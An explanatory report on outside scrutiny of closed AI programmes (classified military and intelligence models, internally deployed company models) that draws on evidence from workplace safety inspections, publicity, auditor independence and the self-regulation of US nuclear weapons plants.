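# Outside Scrutiny and Safety in Closed Government and Military AI Programmes

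## What closed AI programmes are and what outside scrutiny consists of

In a closed programme, people develop or use a technology but keep its workings and safety record from the public. They may classify the work, hold it under state control, or treat it as a company secret. Nuclear weapons laboratories are the standard example. AI now has closed programmes too. Intelligence services train language models on intercepted phone calls, armed forces run commercial models on secret networks, and AI companies use their strongest systems internally before anyone else can.

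Most dangerous industries are subject to external scrutiny, the examination of a programme's safety by people who do not work for it or answer to its leaders. Inspectors check chemical plants, academics study air crashes, and reporters ask questions. External scrutiny differs from accountability, which is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A colonel who must justify a failed test to a general is accountable, but if the general runs the same programme, there has been no external scrutiny. Self-regulation is when the body that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules.

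A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model is usually ordinary today.

Legislators want a firmer line than that, and they have mostly based it on computing power. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). But most of the models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Under an order in the Federal Register (2026), the federal government draws its own line through a classified benchmarking process, so outsiders cannot easily check which models fall under it.

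### Classification, clearance and need to know

Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. The main US rules are in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the text of an executive order that President Obama signed. The order sets three levels, making information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

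To see such information, a person must first be found eligible by an agency, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their official work. The last condition excludes many people with clearances, because a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. A briefing booklet for cleared staff, hosted by The Black Vault, makes the holder of the information responsible for confirming that the person asking needs it. So the people inside a programme often decide which cleared outsiders need access.

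When the threat to particular information is exceptional, a few senior officials may create a "special access programme", which has stricter entry rules and admits few people. Even the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the whole classification system, may be allowed access only for its director and one employee, or for the director alone in the most sensitive programmes.

The same order forbids officials to classify anything in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to save an agency from embarrassment. But officials may classify the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security, and a memo on how a military AI model misreads images in fog is both a record of an error and a description of a vulnerability. An official can therefore classify the memo in good faith, keeping a safety record secret without intending a cover-up.

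Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself secret, so journalists and researchers may not know what to ask for. ChatGPT is four years old, but when the official classifying a record cannot set an earlier release date, the default term is ten years, which the official can extend to 25.

### Four kinds of closed AI programme

In some programmes an agency builds its own model, and the best-documented example is Israeli. In March 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the army's cyber-intelligence Unit 8200 was building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The unit had first asked OpenAI for direct access to its model,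 and OpenAI refused. After October 2023 the unit drew on reservists who worked on language models at Google, Meta and Microsoft. The investigation also mentions a CIA tool for analysing open sources and models under development at British agencies. In the US, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lets agencies develop AI internally where commercial products do not fit.

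More often the model comes from a company, and the agency uses it on a classified network. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes company models already at work in classified settings, for instance to analyse targets in Iran. Those models read secret data but do not learn from it. The Pentagon also plans to let companies train military versions on the secret data itself, in accredited data centres. The department would own the data, and company staff would rarely have access. Classified networks of this sort are usually national security systems, a US legal category for government systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, and are exempt from many ordinary rules. The model does come with the company's usage policy, which sets conditions on what customers may do. This can cause trouble. Parts of the National Security Agency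 (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, lost access to a model called Mythos 5 in June 2026 during a dispute between Anthropic and the government, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

Further training matters for safety because once an agency has retrained a model on secret data, outsiders' tests of the public version no longer describe the model in use. It also makes the model harder to distinguish from agency-built ones. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) covers a new product that lets agencies adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inside classified and disconnected networks. The original maker of such a model may never learn what an agency has done with it.

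Another kind of programme is run by a company that a state steers without owning the work outright. This kind has the least public evidence. China is the usual example, and the evidence there is mostly about money. Quartz, reporting on Stanford University's annual AI index, gives an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds, have put $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. An inspector could not tell from that figure whether any official can suppress a test result or order a model into service, the powers that would make a company's programme closed in the sense that matters here.

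Finally, companies keep models for their own use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some perhaps only internally. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to its chief executive's account in TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Companies use such models in the meantime, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their own successors. Companies keep these models closed out of commercial habit, not because secrecy law requires it, and the habit has grown. The average score on an index of AI companies' openness rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and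 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It then fell to 40, according to Fudan University.

No government is publicly known to train a frontier model itself. Stanford HAI sorts the 95 notable models of 2025 by who made them, and it has no government category. Companies made 87, companies and universities together made 5, a university made 1, and "other" bodies made 2. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a large customer for a technology that it did not design and cannot replicate. Even the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science effort that officials compared to the Manhattan Project at its launch, relies on industry for $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's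 *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) had to treat a government-run project as hypothetical when she worked out how to make one safe in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

This evidence is incomplete, because a list of published models cannot include a secret one, and a former NSA official could not reveal an exception if he knew of it. Still, a hidden frontier project would have to hide a great many chips and engineers as well as the model, and one Taiwanese foundry makes nearly all the world's AI chips. It seems unlikely that any Western government has managed this. The public record supports less confidence about China.

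### Who looks from outside, and what it could change

The public and the press have no right to enter any facility, so they rely on leaks, records requests and people willing to talk. The Unit 8200 story came out because an intelligence officer described the project in a little-noticed conference lecture, and three security sources then confirmed it. The army declined to answer specific questions, citing sensitivity, and gave a general assurance that its process was rigorous. The reporters could establish that the model existed and what went into it, but not whether it was in use or how often it was wrong.

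Independent researchers know what to test for, but they need permission to examine anything unreleased. In autumn 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

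Regulators differ from both because they have a legal right to inspect, and sometimes to punish. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate US government departments, only partly fit this group. They work inside the department but report to Congress as well as to its head. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the White House has placed accountability for American military AI in the chain of command rather than with external regulators.

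The most obvious way these people can make a programme safer is by finding faults. A researcher who tries inputs the developers never thought of can find failures they missed. Reporters rarely catch technical flaws, but they do catch misuse, and regulators can demand maintenance logs. Finding faults does not require publicity, so a cleared evaluator (an outside expert with a security clearance who may examine secret systems but not publish freely) can do it as well as anyone.

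Deterrence works before anybody has found anything. Suppose that skipping a test saves a manager ten units of trouble, and that being caught would cost him a hundred. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected cost is twenty, so he runs the test. Now put the programme behind a fence. The chance of discovery drops to one in ten, and since no newspaper can print the story the cost drops to fifty. The expected cost is now five, and he skips the test. Secrecy hits deterrence twice, which is why a modest loss of outside attention could have a large effect on a manager who was near the margin. (It will have none on one who would have run the test anyway.)

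Scrutiny can also help operators learn from one another, usually through incident reports. These are notices to an overseer, required or voluntary, that a system failed or nearly caused harm. If a regulator collects and circulates them, many operators can learn from one operator's incident. Classification prevents this even between two secret programmes, since an engineer in one has no obvious need to know about a near miss in the other. People in a closed programme lose less than those outside, because they can still read reports from outside.

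The last effect is the correction of group error, a mistake that a whole team makes because its members share the same training and the same hopes for the result. Adding insiders does little to correct it. Someone who starts from different assumptions and has no stake in the answer helps more. In METR's work at Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. A third and fourth reader would have been useful, but the redactions ruled them out.

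### Access, independence and power to compel

An overseer's value depends on whether it can see the facts (access), judge them freely (independence), and force a change (power to compel).

Suppose a factory inspector may enter whenever she likes and finds a metal press with no guard. Her access is excellent. She is also independent, because the state pays her and she may write what she thinks. But she has no power to fine anyone or compel any change, so the owner can leave the press as it is.

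A factory inspector who cannot impose fines is still useful. An owner who had not noticed a missing machine guard will probably fit one when she points it out, and if she publishes her report, his workers and insurer will read it, which can have the same effect as a fine. If the factory and her report are both secret, any change depends on the owner's goodwill. A cleared evaluator of a closed AI programme is in the same position. Overseers therefore need formal powers most in closed programmes, and an overseer who has only access can seem more effective than he is.

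The history of American coal mine inspection shows that the power to compel has several parts: rules to apply, authority to give orders, and penalties for ignoring them. The Bureau of Mines, founded in 1910, could at first only research and investigate. According to MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, inspectors gained the right to enter mines in 1941, but Congress gave them no safety rules to apply. As Forbes (1954) wrote in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, they had "no power to require compliance with their recommendations". Congress wrote safety standards in 1947 but provided no means of enforcing them, and let them lapse after a year. Inspectors could not order miners out of a mine in imminent danger until 1952. According to MSHA's *1952 Federal Coal Mine Safety Act passed* (2015), operators then faced civil penalties only for defying such an order or for keeping inspectors out.

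The same tests apply to AI. METR had a high level of access at Anthropic and could state its own conclusions, but the company controlled how much of the evidence METR could show, and METR had no authority to make the company do anything. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a government project whose overseer would have far more authority, a board of technical experts whom Congress would empower to approve or block the training of each new model. The board might not be independent, however, since its members would depend on the project for everything they knew.

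### Harm, or only a hidden record?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether closure harms safety or only hides a record that is no worse than anyone else's. A secret programme with no known accidents may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence either way on how carefully companies treat the models they keep to themselves.

There is a respectable case that closure does little harm. A secret programme may have more money and stricter discipline than a commercial firm, fewer users to protect, and no launch date to meet. Keeping a dangerous method out of other hands is itself a safety measure, and staff may be franker about mistakes that will never reach a newspaper. But closure also weakens or removes the four effects of scrutiny. The mechanisms on both sides are real, and argument alone cannot settle which are larger.

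The most useful evidence comes from comparing closed programmes whose files later became public with open programmes that did similar work. Files tend to become public after a scandal, a lawsuit or a disaster, so the secret programmes that can now be studied are probably worse than the typical one. Quiet successes remain secret, as do any failures that nobody has yet discovered.

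## How much outside scrutiny improves safety in ordinary industries

Economists can measure the effect of outside scrutiny on safety much better in ordinary industries than in secret programmes, because they can compare thousands of similar workplaces, regulators collect injury records from many of them, and a few regulators have chosen which ones to inspect by lottery. The best studies suggest that one inspection prevents slightly under a tenth of serious injuries at a dangerous workplace. Publicity may prevent more where workers can act on it, but one of the best-known findings on publicity did not hold up when re-examined.

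### Inspections

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is almost useless for measuring whether inspections improve safety. Inspectors go where people have been hurt, so the places they visit have worse records. Injuries also tend to fall by themselves after a bad year, which makes inspections that follow one look more effective than they are. And inspections make firms keep better records, which can raise the number of reported injuries. Levine's (2012) testimony to a House subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gave an example from the late 1980s. The federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, presumably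 because the plants recorded more of their injuries rather than because accidents had doubled.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (*Science*, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones of similar size in the same industries and regions. They measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own injury logs. An inspection gives a firm no new reason to record these claims differently. Injuries fell 9.4 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of claims fell 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

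They also looked for damage to the businesses and found none. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. The sales estimate was imprecise, however, and was consistent with anything from an 8 percent fall to a 9 percent rise.

The word "randomized" in the title slightly overstates the study's design. The researchers did not have the list from which California drew firms by lottery, so they had to assemble their own comparison group instead of using the firms that were not picked. For this reason, the Department of Labor's review of the study rates the causal evidence "moderate".

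From 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates each year, and where a local office could not visit them all, software chose at random which ones it would visit. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, covers 13,251 workplaces from the 2001 to 2010 lists. Workplaces picked for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries that led to days off work than those not picked, averaged over that year and the next three. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about seven times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five. The foundation called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

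Yet Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report from the same lottery that each inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. The 3 percent figure compares every workplace the lottery picked with every one it passed over. But about a fifth of the first group were never inspected in those four years, and about a quarter of the second group were inspected later anyway. The lottery therefore changed the number of inspections by much less than it seems, and each inspection must have reduced injuries by more than 3 percent. The 9 percent figure is the better guide to what an inspection achieves, but the evidence that inspections have any effect comes from the 3 percent figure, and that evidence is not overwhelming.

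Studies using other methods mostly agree. OSHA put a workplace on the list if its injury rate passed a cutoff, so researchers can compare workplaces just above and just below it. In an online appendix, Johnson and colleagues found about 7 percent fewer serious injuries the next year among those just above. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) used the same cutoff and estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers, with the clearest effect in manufacturing. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, describes two randomised studies of targeted inspections, one of which found no effect. In that study, firms outside the targeting programme were much more likely to have had a recent inspection of some other kind, so it may partly have compared one group of inspected firms with another.

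If scrutiny deters unsafe practices, workplaces at high risk of a visit should improve before anyone comes. Johnson and colleagues tested this too. Workplaces just above the cutoff were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. Despite the higher risk of inspection, the ones that happened to escape a visit were no safer. Across three versions of the test, the difference in injuries was 3 percent or less, and none was distinguishable from zero.

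That looks bad for deterrence until one learns that OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list. They found out when an inspector walked in. The cutoffs also depended on injury rates from two years before, and usually moved from year to year. A manager cannot respond to a risk he has not heard about, so the test shows mainly that a secret threat of inspection is wasted. (It cannot show what would happen if OSHA stopped inspecting altogether, because every workplace in the study faced some chance of a visit.)

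The effect of inspections also depends on which workplaces inspectors visit. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, according to Johnson and colleagues in The Regulatory Review. Their article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of visits by choosing the workplaces most likely to improve. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. But a regulator can make such predictions only if it has records from workplaces it has not visited.

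### Publicity

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, either $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. It did not announce the rule. Where the cutoff is $40,000, a company with a $39,000 penalty and one with a $41,000 penalty have probably committed similar violations, but the second is far more likely to appear in the local paper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this difference to study how publicity about one company affects others.

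After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's violations, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017) put the drop at 1.7 violations and noted that an inspection reduces a workplace's own later violations by 28 to 48 percent. Publicity about a neighbour's penalty therefore appears to have reduced violations more than an inspection would. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release.

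The figure of 210 depends on how many similar workplaces are near an offender, as well as on how much managers dislike bad press. The 2017 draft gave it as "at least 40". Johnson (2022), in slides on the finished paper, explains that similar workplaces within 50 kilometres improved about 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. If 210 comes from the same calculation, the average offender had roughly 280 such neighbours. The figure would be far smaller for an offender with three.

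Violation counts also include only what OSHA's inspectors record. Johnson had a better check, since OSHA must respond when a worker dies or an accident puts several in hospital. Inspections prompted by these events also became less common around publicised offenders, and that decline is harder to attribute to changes in what inspectors record.

Neighbouring workplaces improved only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), an article about the paper. The effects were also larger in areas with healthy local newspapers. The likely explanation is that workers with leverage read about the penalty and use it to demand changes at their own plant, and that managers make changes first because they expect those demands.

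Mining offers a cleaner test of whether it matters who reads safety records. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, owners of US mines who file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law only made them easier for investors to come across. Christensen and three colleagues compared the mines of 151 such owners with mines whose owners do not file. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity also fell. The safety gains are large for information that anyone could already look up, but companies that file differ from those that do not, and the comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise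 have followed the same trends.

Newspaper closures offer a test of what happens when outside scrutiny falls. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) followed the local facilities of publicly listed companies and found that after a closure, violations rose by only 1.1 percent but penalties rose by 15.2 percent. If penalties track seriousness, this suggests that misconduct became more serious more than it became more frequent. Newspapers may close in places where business is already going badly, although Heese and colleagues report that local economic conditions do not explain the result. The counts also include only violations that regulators caught, so if regulators used to get tips from the newspaper, the true increase is larger.

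Los Angeles began grading restaurants on hygiene in 1998, and in 2003 Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20 percent as a result. This became the standard example of how disclosure protects people. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the finding with much more data, and the effect disappeared. The original study covered 1995 to 1999, while an earlier draft by Ho and colleagues describes hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella records from 1964 to 2015. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California, and illness there would have fallen as the outbreak passed, even without grades. The original comparison of Los Angeles with the rest of California attributed that fall to the grades.

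Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but acknowledged that the fall in foodborne illness is pronounced only against central and northern California and is insignificant against the rest of Southern California. Their conclusion could still hold if grading in Los Angeles also improved kitchen hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, ask whether it cut illness by 20 percent across the whole region. So large an effect from grade cards in restaurant windows seems unlikely, and Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument.

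The mistake stood for sixteen years, and a second team could correct it only because they had access to the hospital records. This is a reason to trust the surviving studies a little more, and to worry about any safety claim whose underlying data only the operator may see.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed how auditors were picked and paid, so that auditors no longer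 had a financial reason to please the plant. Those auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions.

This study is the best evidence available on independence. Auditors in both groups could enter the plant and take samples, so they had the same access and differed only in their incentives. Because the reform changed several things about an auditor's position at once, the main result cannot show which change had the most effect. The result also depended on a regulator who would act on a bad report.

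The old reports were arguably worse than no reports, because an official who read them would have believed the plants were obeying the law. The same conflict of interest can arise wherever those being examined pay the examiner, as when AI developers pay outside evaluators to test their models.

Chinese accident statistics are another case of figures piling up just under a limit, a useful warning sign that they may have been manipulated. In 2004 the government gave each province annual "death ceilings" for workplace and other accidents, and officials who exceeded a ceiling harmed their chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that reported deaths break off sharply at the ceiling. Actual deaths would not follow that pattern, so some officials were probably adjusting the figures. Provinces that also gave municipal officials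 safety incentives had larger declines in accidental deaths. Some of that decline may be real, but the evidence for it comes from the same kind of reporting.

Johnson and colleagues checked OSHA's data for clustering of American workplaces just under the injury rate that would have put them on the inspection list, and found none. Firms had little chance to aim just below the cutoff because it was hard to predict, and OSHA audited a random sample of reports and fined firms heavily for false ones. An overseer who sets a reporting threshold for a secret programme could also make it hard to predict, and back it with random audits and heavy penalties for false reports. If the reported figures are released, people without a clearance can check whether they cluster suspiciously below the limit.

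### When the operator is the state

Most of these studies concern private firms regulated by the government, but many closed programmes belong to the government itself. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. Their records covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, according to the Acton Institute's *Who protects us from government polluters*.

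Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9 percent more likely than private ones to be breaking the Clean Air Act, and 20 percent more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. When they did, they were 20 percent less likely to be fined. According to an LSE summary of the study, public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones and were 29 percent more likely to commit monitoring violations, which are failures to test the water or report the results as required.

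Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to incentives. A public agency that dislikes a rule can appeal to politicians over the regulator's head. Fines may also deter public agencies less, because they have no owners whose profits would fall. However, these plants were not assigned to public ownership at random. A town may own its waterworks because no company wanted them, and old pipes would then explain some of the gap. The differences in punishment also vary in size, and some are small. Public violators of the Clean Air Act were only 1 percent less likely to face a punitive sanction, and public water utilities were 3 percent less likely to face formal enforcement.

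Even so, the monitoring figure should worry anyone who oversees a state programme. These plants were open to inspection and worked under published rules, so secrecy cannot explain the gap. State ownership alone was enough for weaker record-keeping, and a secret weapons plant is also closed to outsiders.

A private firm can also get some of the state's protection by hiring former senior officials. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied worker deaths at Chinese companies, counting a company as connected if a top executive had held a high government post. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* gives raw rates for 2008 to 2013 of 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees at connected firms and 0.024 at others. Fisman and Wang's preferred estimate is that connected firms had two to three times the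 death rate of other firms. The pattern also holds when they compare the same company at different times, so a tendency for dangerous firms to hire former officials cannot fully explain it.

In the published version, Fisman and Wang add that connected firms without fatalities got fewer reports of major safety violations, which suggests that inspectors were ignoring violations. The gap in deaths was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting targets. That could mean that ambitious regulators protected workers or that they had a reason to count fewer deaths, and the second is hard to rule out given what happened at the death ceilings. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Fisman and Wang's 2013 draft put it at five times.

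### What these effects mean for one plant

Workplaces on OSHA's list of dangerous sites that were not picked in the federal inspection lottery averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year. If an American metalworks on that list with 200 employees had the same average, it would have 23 injuries over five years that were bad enough to make someone miss work. An inspection that cut this by 9 percent would prevent about two of them. Johnson and colleagues value the harm from a serious injury at about $53,500 in 2018 prices, so the inspection would be worth about $107,000. According to Arnold Ventures, an inspection costs OSHA about $3,400. These figures leave out what the metalworks itself spends on repairs.

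If OSHA publicises one plant's penalties, Johnson's figures imply that an inspector would find 1.7 fewer violations at a similar plant three kilometres away, a 73 percent drop from about 2.3 to 0.6. If unions in the area were weak, she would still find 2.3. If the local newspaper closed instead, violations would rise by 1.1 percent, or about one more for every forty such plants.

Political protection has a larger effect, but over a longer time. At the raw Chinese rates, a plant of this size would have a worker's death about every 60 years if its company were politically connected and about every 210 years if not.

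Nobody inside the metalworks could notice most of this. The inspection lowers the average only from 4.6 serious injuries a year to 4.2, and with an average of 4.6, a year with two and a year with seven are both ordinary. The manager may sincerely believe that the inspection made no difference, or that her plant has never needed outsiders, but her experience is no evidence either way. Likewise, the director of a secret programme cannot show from a clean record whether the programme needs outside scrutiny.

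### Rare catastrophes

The 9 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to explosions, reactor accidents or other once-in-a-generation events, because the inspection studies mostly count injuries common enough to appear in yearly totals. An inspector can see a missing machine guard and cite a rule about it. But a plant can install every guard and reduce crushed hands by a third without fixing a corroded valve that later destroys the building.

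A similar study could not show whether inspections prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare. If 100 plants each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of blowing up in any year, there will be an explosion about every ten years on average. If inspections prevent 9 percent of explosions, there will be one about every eleven years. By the usual formula, a study would need around 1,800 explosions in the uninspected group alone to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The accident record therefore cannot show whether an inspectorate for such plants works. Its supporters and critics both have to rely on precursors such as near misses, overdue maintenance and failed tests, so it matters a great deal who is allowed to see them.

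Two results are closer to the subject. Johnson found that serious accidents, the kind that kill a worker or put several in hospital, became rarer near publicised offenders. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* estimates that in the second year after a disaster at an American coal mine, accident rates at other mines in the same state were 18 to 80 percent lower and productivity was 11 percent lower. The range is very wide, but even its low end is twice the effect of an inspection. The operators of those mines had seen the consequences of an accident, and they could not have reacted to a disaster that was kept secret.

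The same paper estimates that, at standard values for lives and injuries, the lost productivity cost about two and a half times what the extra safety was worth. Scrutiny is not always this expensive, since California's inspections caused no detectable harm to business, but frightened companies can spend more on safety than it is worth. The same spending might be worthwhile where the next accident could kill thousands, but the coal figures don't show whether it would be.

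Publicity probably loses most of its effect in a closed programme. Johnson's "Regulation by Shaming" estimated that one press release about a workplace's safety violations improved compliance as much as 210 inspections, but that effect depended on hundreds of similar workplaces nearby and on unionised workers. A classified laboratory may have two or three peers in the world, and its staff cannot take a grievance to a newspaper.

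The results about incentives should carry over best to rare accidents, because they do not depend on how often accidents happen. Officials who will lose a promotion over a number have a reason to understate it, whether it counts falls from ladders or failed containment tests. Public agencies that are not deterred by fines for dirty water will presumably not be deterred by fines for a leaking tank. Auditors' independence may matter even more when accidents are rare. In Gujarat, someone else could measure the smoke again to check an auditor's reading. But if an auditor reports that a plant has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster when the true figure is one in a thousand, nobody can take a second reading, and the plant will most likely run for decades without an accident that would reveal the error.

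## What happened when secret weapons programmes policed themselves

Weapons programmes are the best-documented examples of organisations regulating themselves in secret, because outsiders eventually examined the files, soil and gravestones that several programmes left behind. In the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the organisation that made the weapons also judged whether the work was safe. Secrecy let American weapons plants escape environmental law for about a decade longer than private factories, and it probably led to deaths in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. It seems mainly to have protected reputations at Windscale in England.

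A cover-up that begins after an accident cannot have caused it, but it can still do harm if people go on drinking contaminated water or another plant repeats the mistake. It is harder to judge whether earlier secrecy contributed to an accident, because that means guessing what an outside inspector would have found and whether anyone would have listened.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its weapons plants

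For the American nuclear industry's first decades, a single agency oversaw it. Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, according to *Governing Legislation*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's outline of the laws behind it. The Atomic Energy Commission's officials were supposed to encourage companies to build reactors and to refuse permission when a reactor was unsafe.

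In October 1974 President Ford signed the law that broke up the commission. From January 1975 the new NRC regulated civilian reactors, while another agency took over weapons and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*, the official history. The NRC (2014) describes this as separating the regulator from the promoter. That is accurate for power stations, but the weapons plants got no outside regulator. The Department of Energy owned them, hired companies such as Rockwell and Westinghouse to run them, and set the rules for their radioactive waste. It was also the only federal agency exempt from OSHA regulation, according to High Country News' *Workers need protection*, so the department and its contractors were meant to enforce workplace safety standards on themselves.

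People living near the plants knew little about the results. *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the department had historically avoided telling the public about releases from the plants. The study listed contaminated soil or groundwater at all 14 of the weapons complex's main facilities, which were spread across 13 states.

Rocky Flats, which made plutonium "triggers" for warheads, was 26 kilometres from the centre of Denver, and about 80,000 people lived within five kilometres. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969, and wind spread more plutonium from leaking barrels. Fernald, a uranium plant in farming country near Cincinnati, contaminated its soil, groundwater and streams. Hanford in Washington State made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. *Managing the Environmental Cleanup of DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1991), a report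 by Congress's auditors at GAO, described delays in dealing with almost 57 million gallons (about 216 million litres) of highly radioactive waste still held in Hanford's underground tanks.

The extent of the contamination took about forty years to emerge. In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats to look for documents showing that the plant had broken environmental rules. Rockwell lost its contract to run the plant that year, and plutonium work stopped six months after the raid. Fernald stopped production in 1990. The Energy Department's cleanup plan for 1992 to 1996 alone would cost more than $30 billion, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that most people expected this to pay only for finding out what contamination was there. The whole cleanup might cost hundreds of billions.

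The harm to people is much less certain than the harm to land. The department maintained that the contamination posed no imminent threat to public health. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be true, but found that the department lacked the evidence to support it. Illness among the neighbours was plausible, but the available data could not confirm it or rule it out.

Secrecy had also let the plants bury large quantities of waste without properly recording where it was or what it contained. Each site therefore needed about five more years of surveying before workers could start an effective clean-up. An outside inspector could have demanded an inventory in 1960, when it would have cost very little.

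### The 1974 split as a comparison

The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission resembles an experiment. From 1975, two branches of the same country's nuclear industry that had shared a parent agency had different kinds of overseer. Fifteen years later the weapons plants were shutting down, with contamination far greater than at any licensed power station. A reactor overseen by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, but the accident released little radioactivity.

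However, weapons plants would have been dirtier than power stations under any regulator. A power station keeps its fuel sealed in metal rods, while a plutonium plant dissolves used fuel in acid to get the plutonium out, which leaves large volumes of intensely radioactive liquid.

The weapons plants were also older. Most of those operating in 1991 were more than 30 years old, so they had run for at least fourteen years before the 1975 split, when the same commission was responsible for both branches. The split cannot explain any contamination from those years. A fair test would compare how fast each branch was contaminating its land before and after 1975, but the weapons plants' records are too poor for that.

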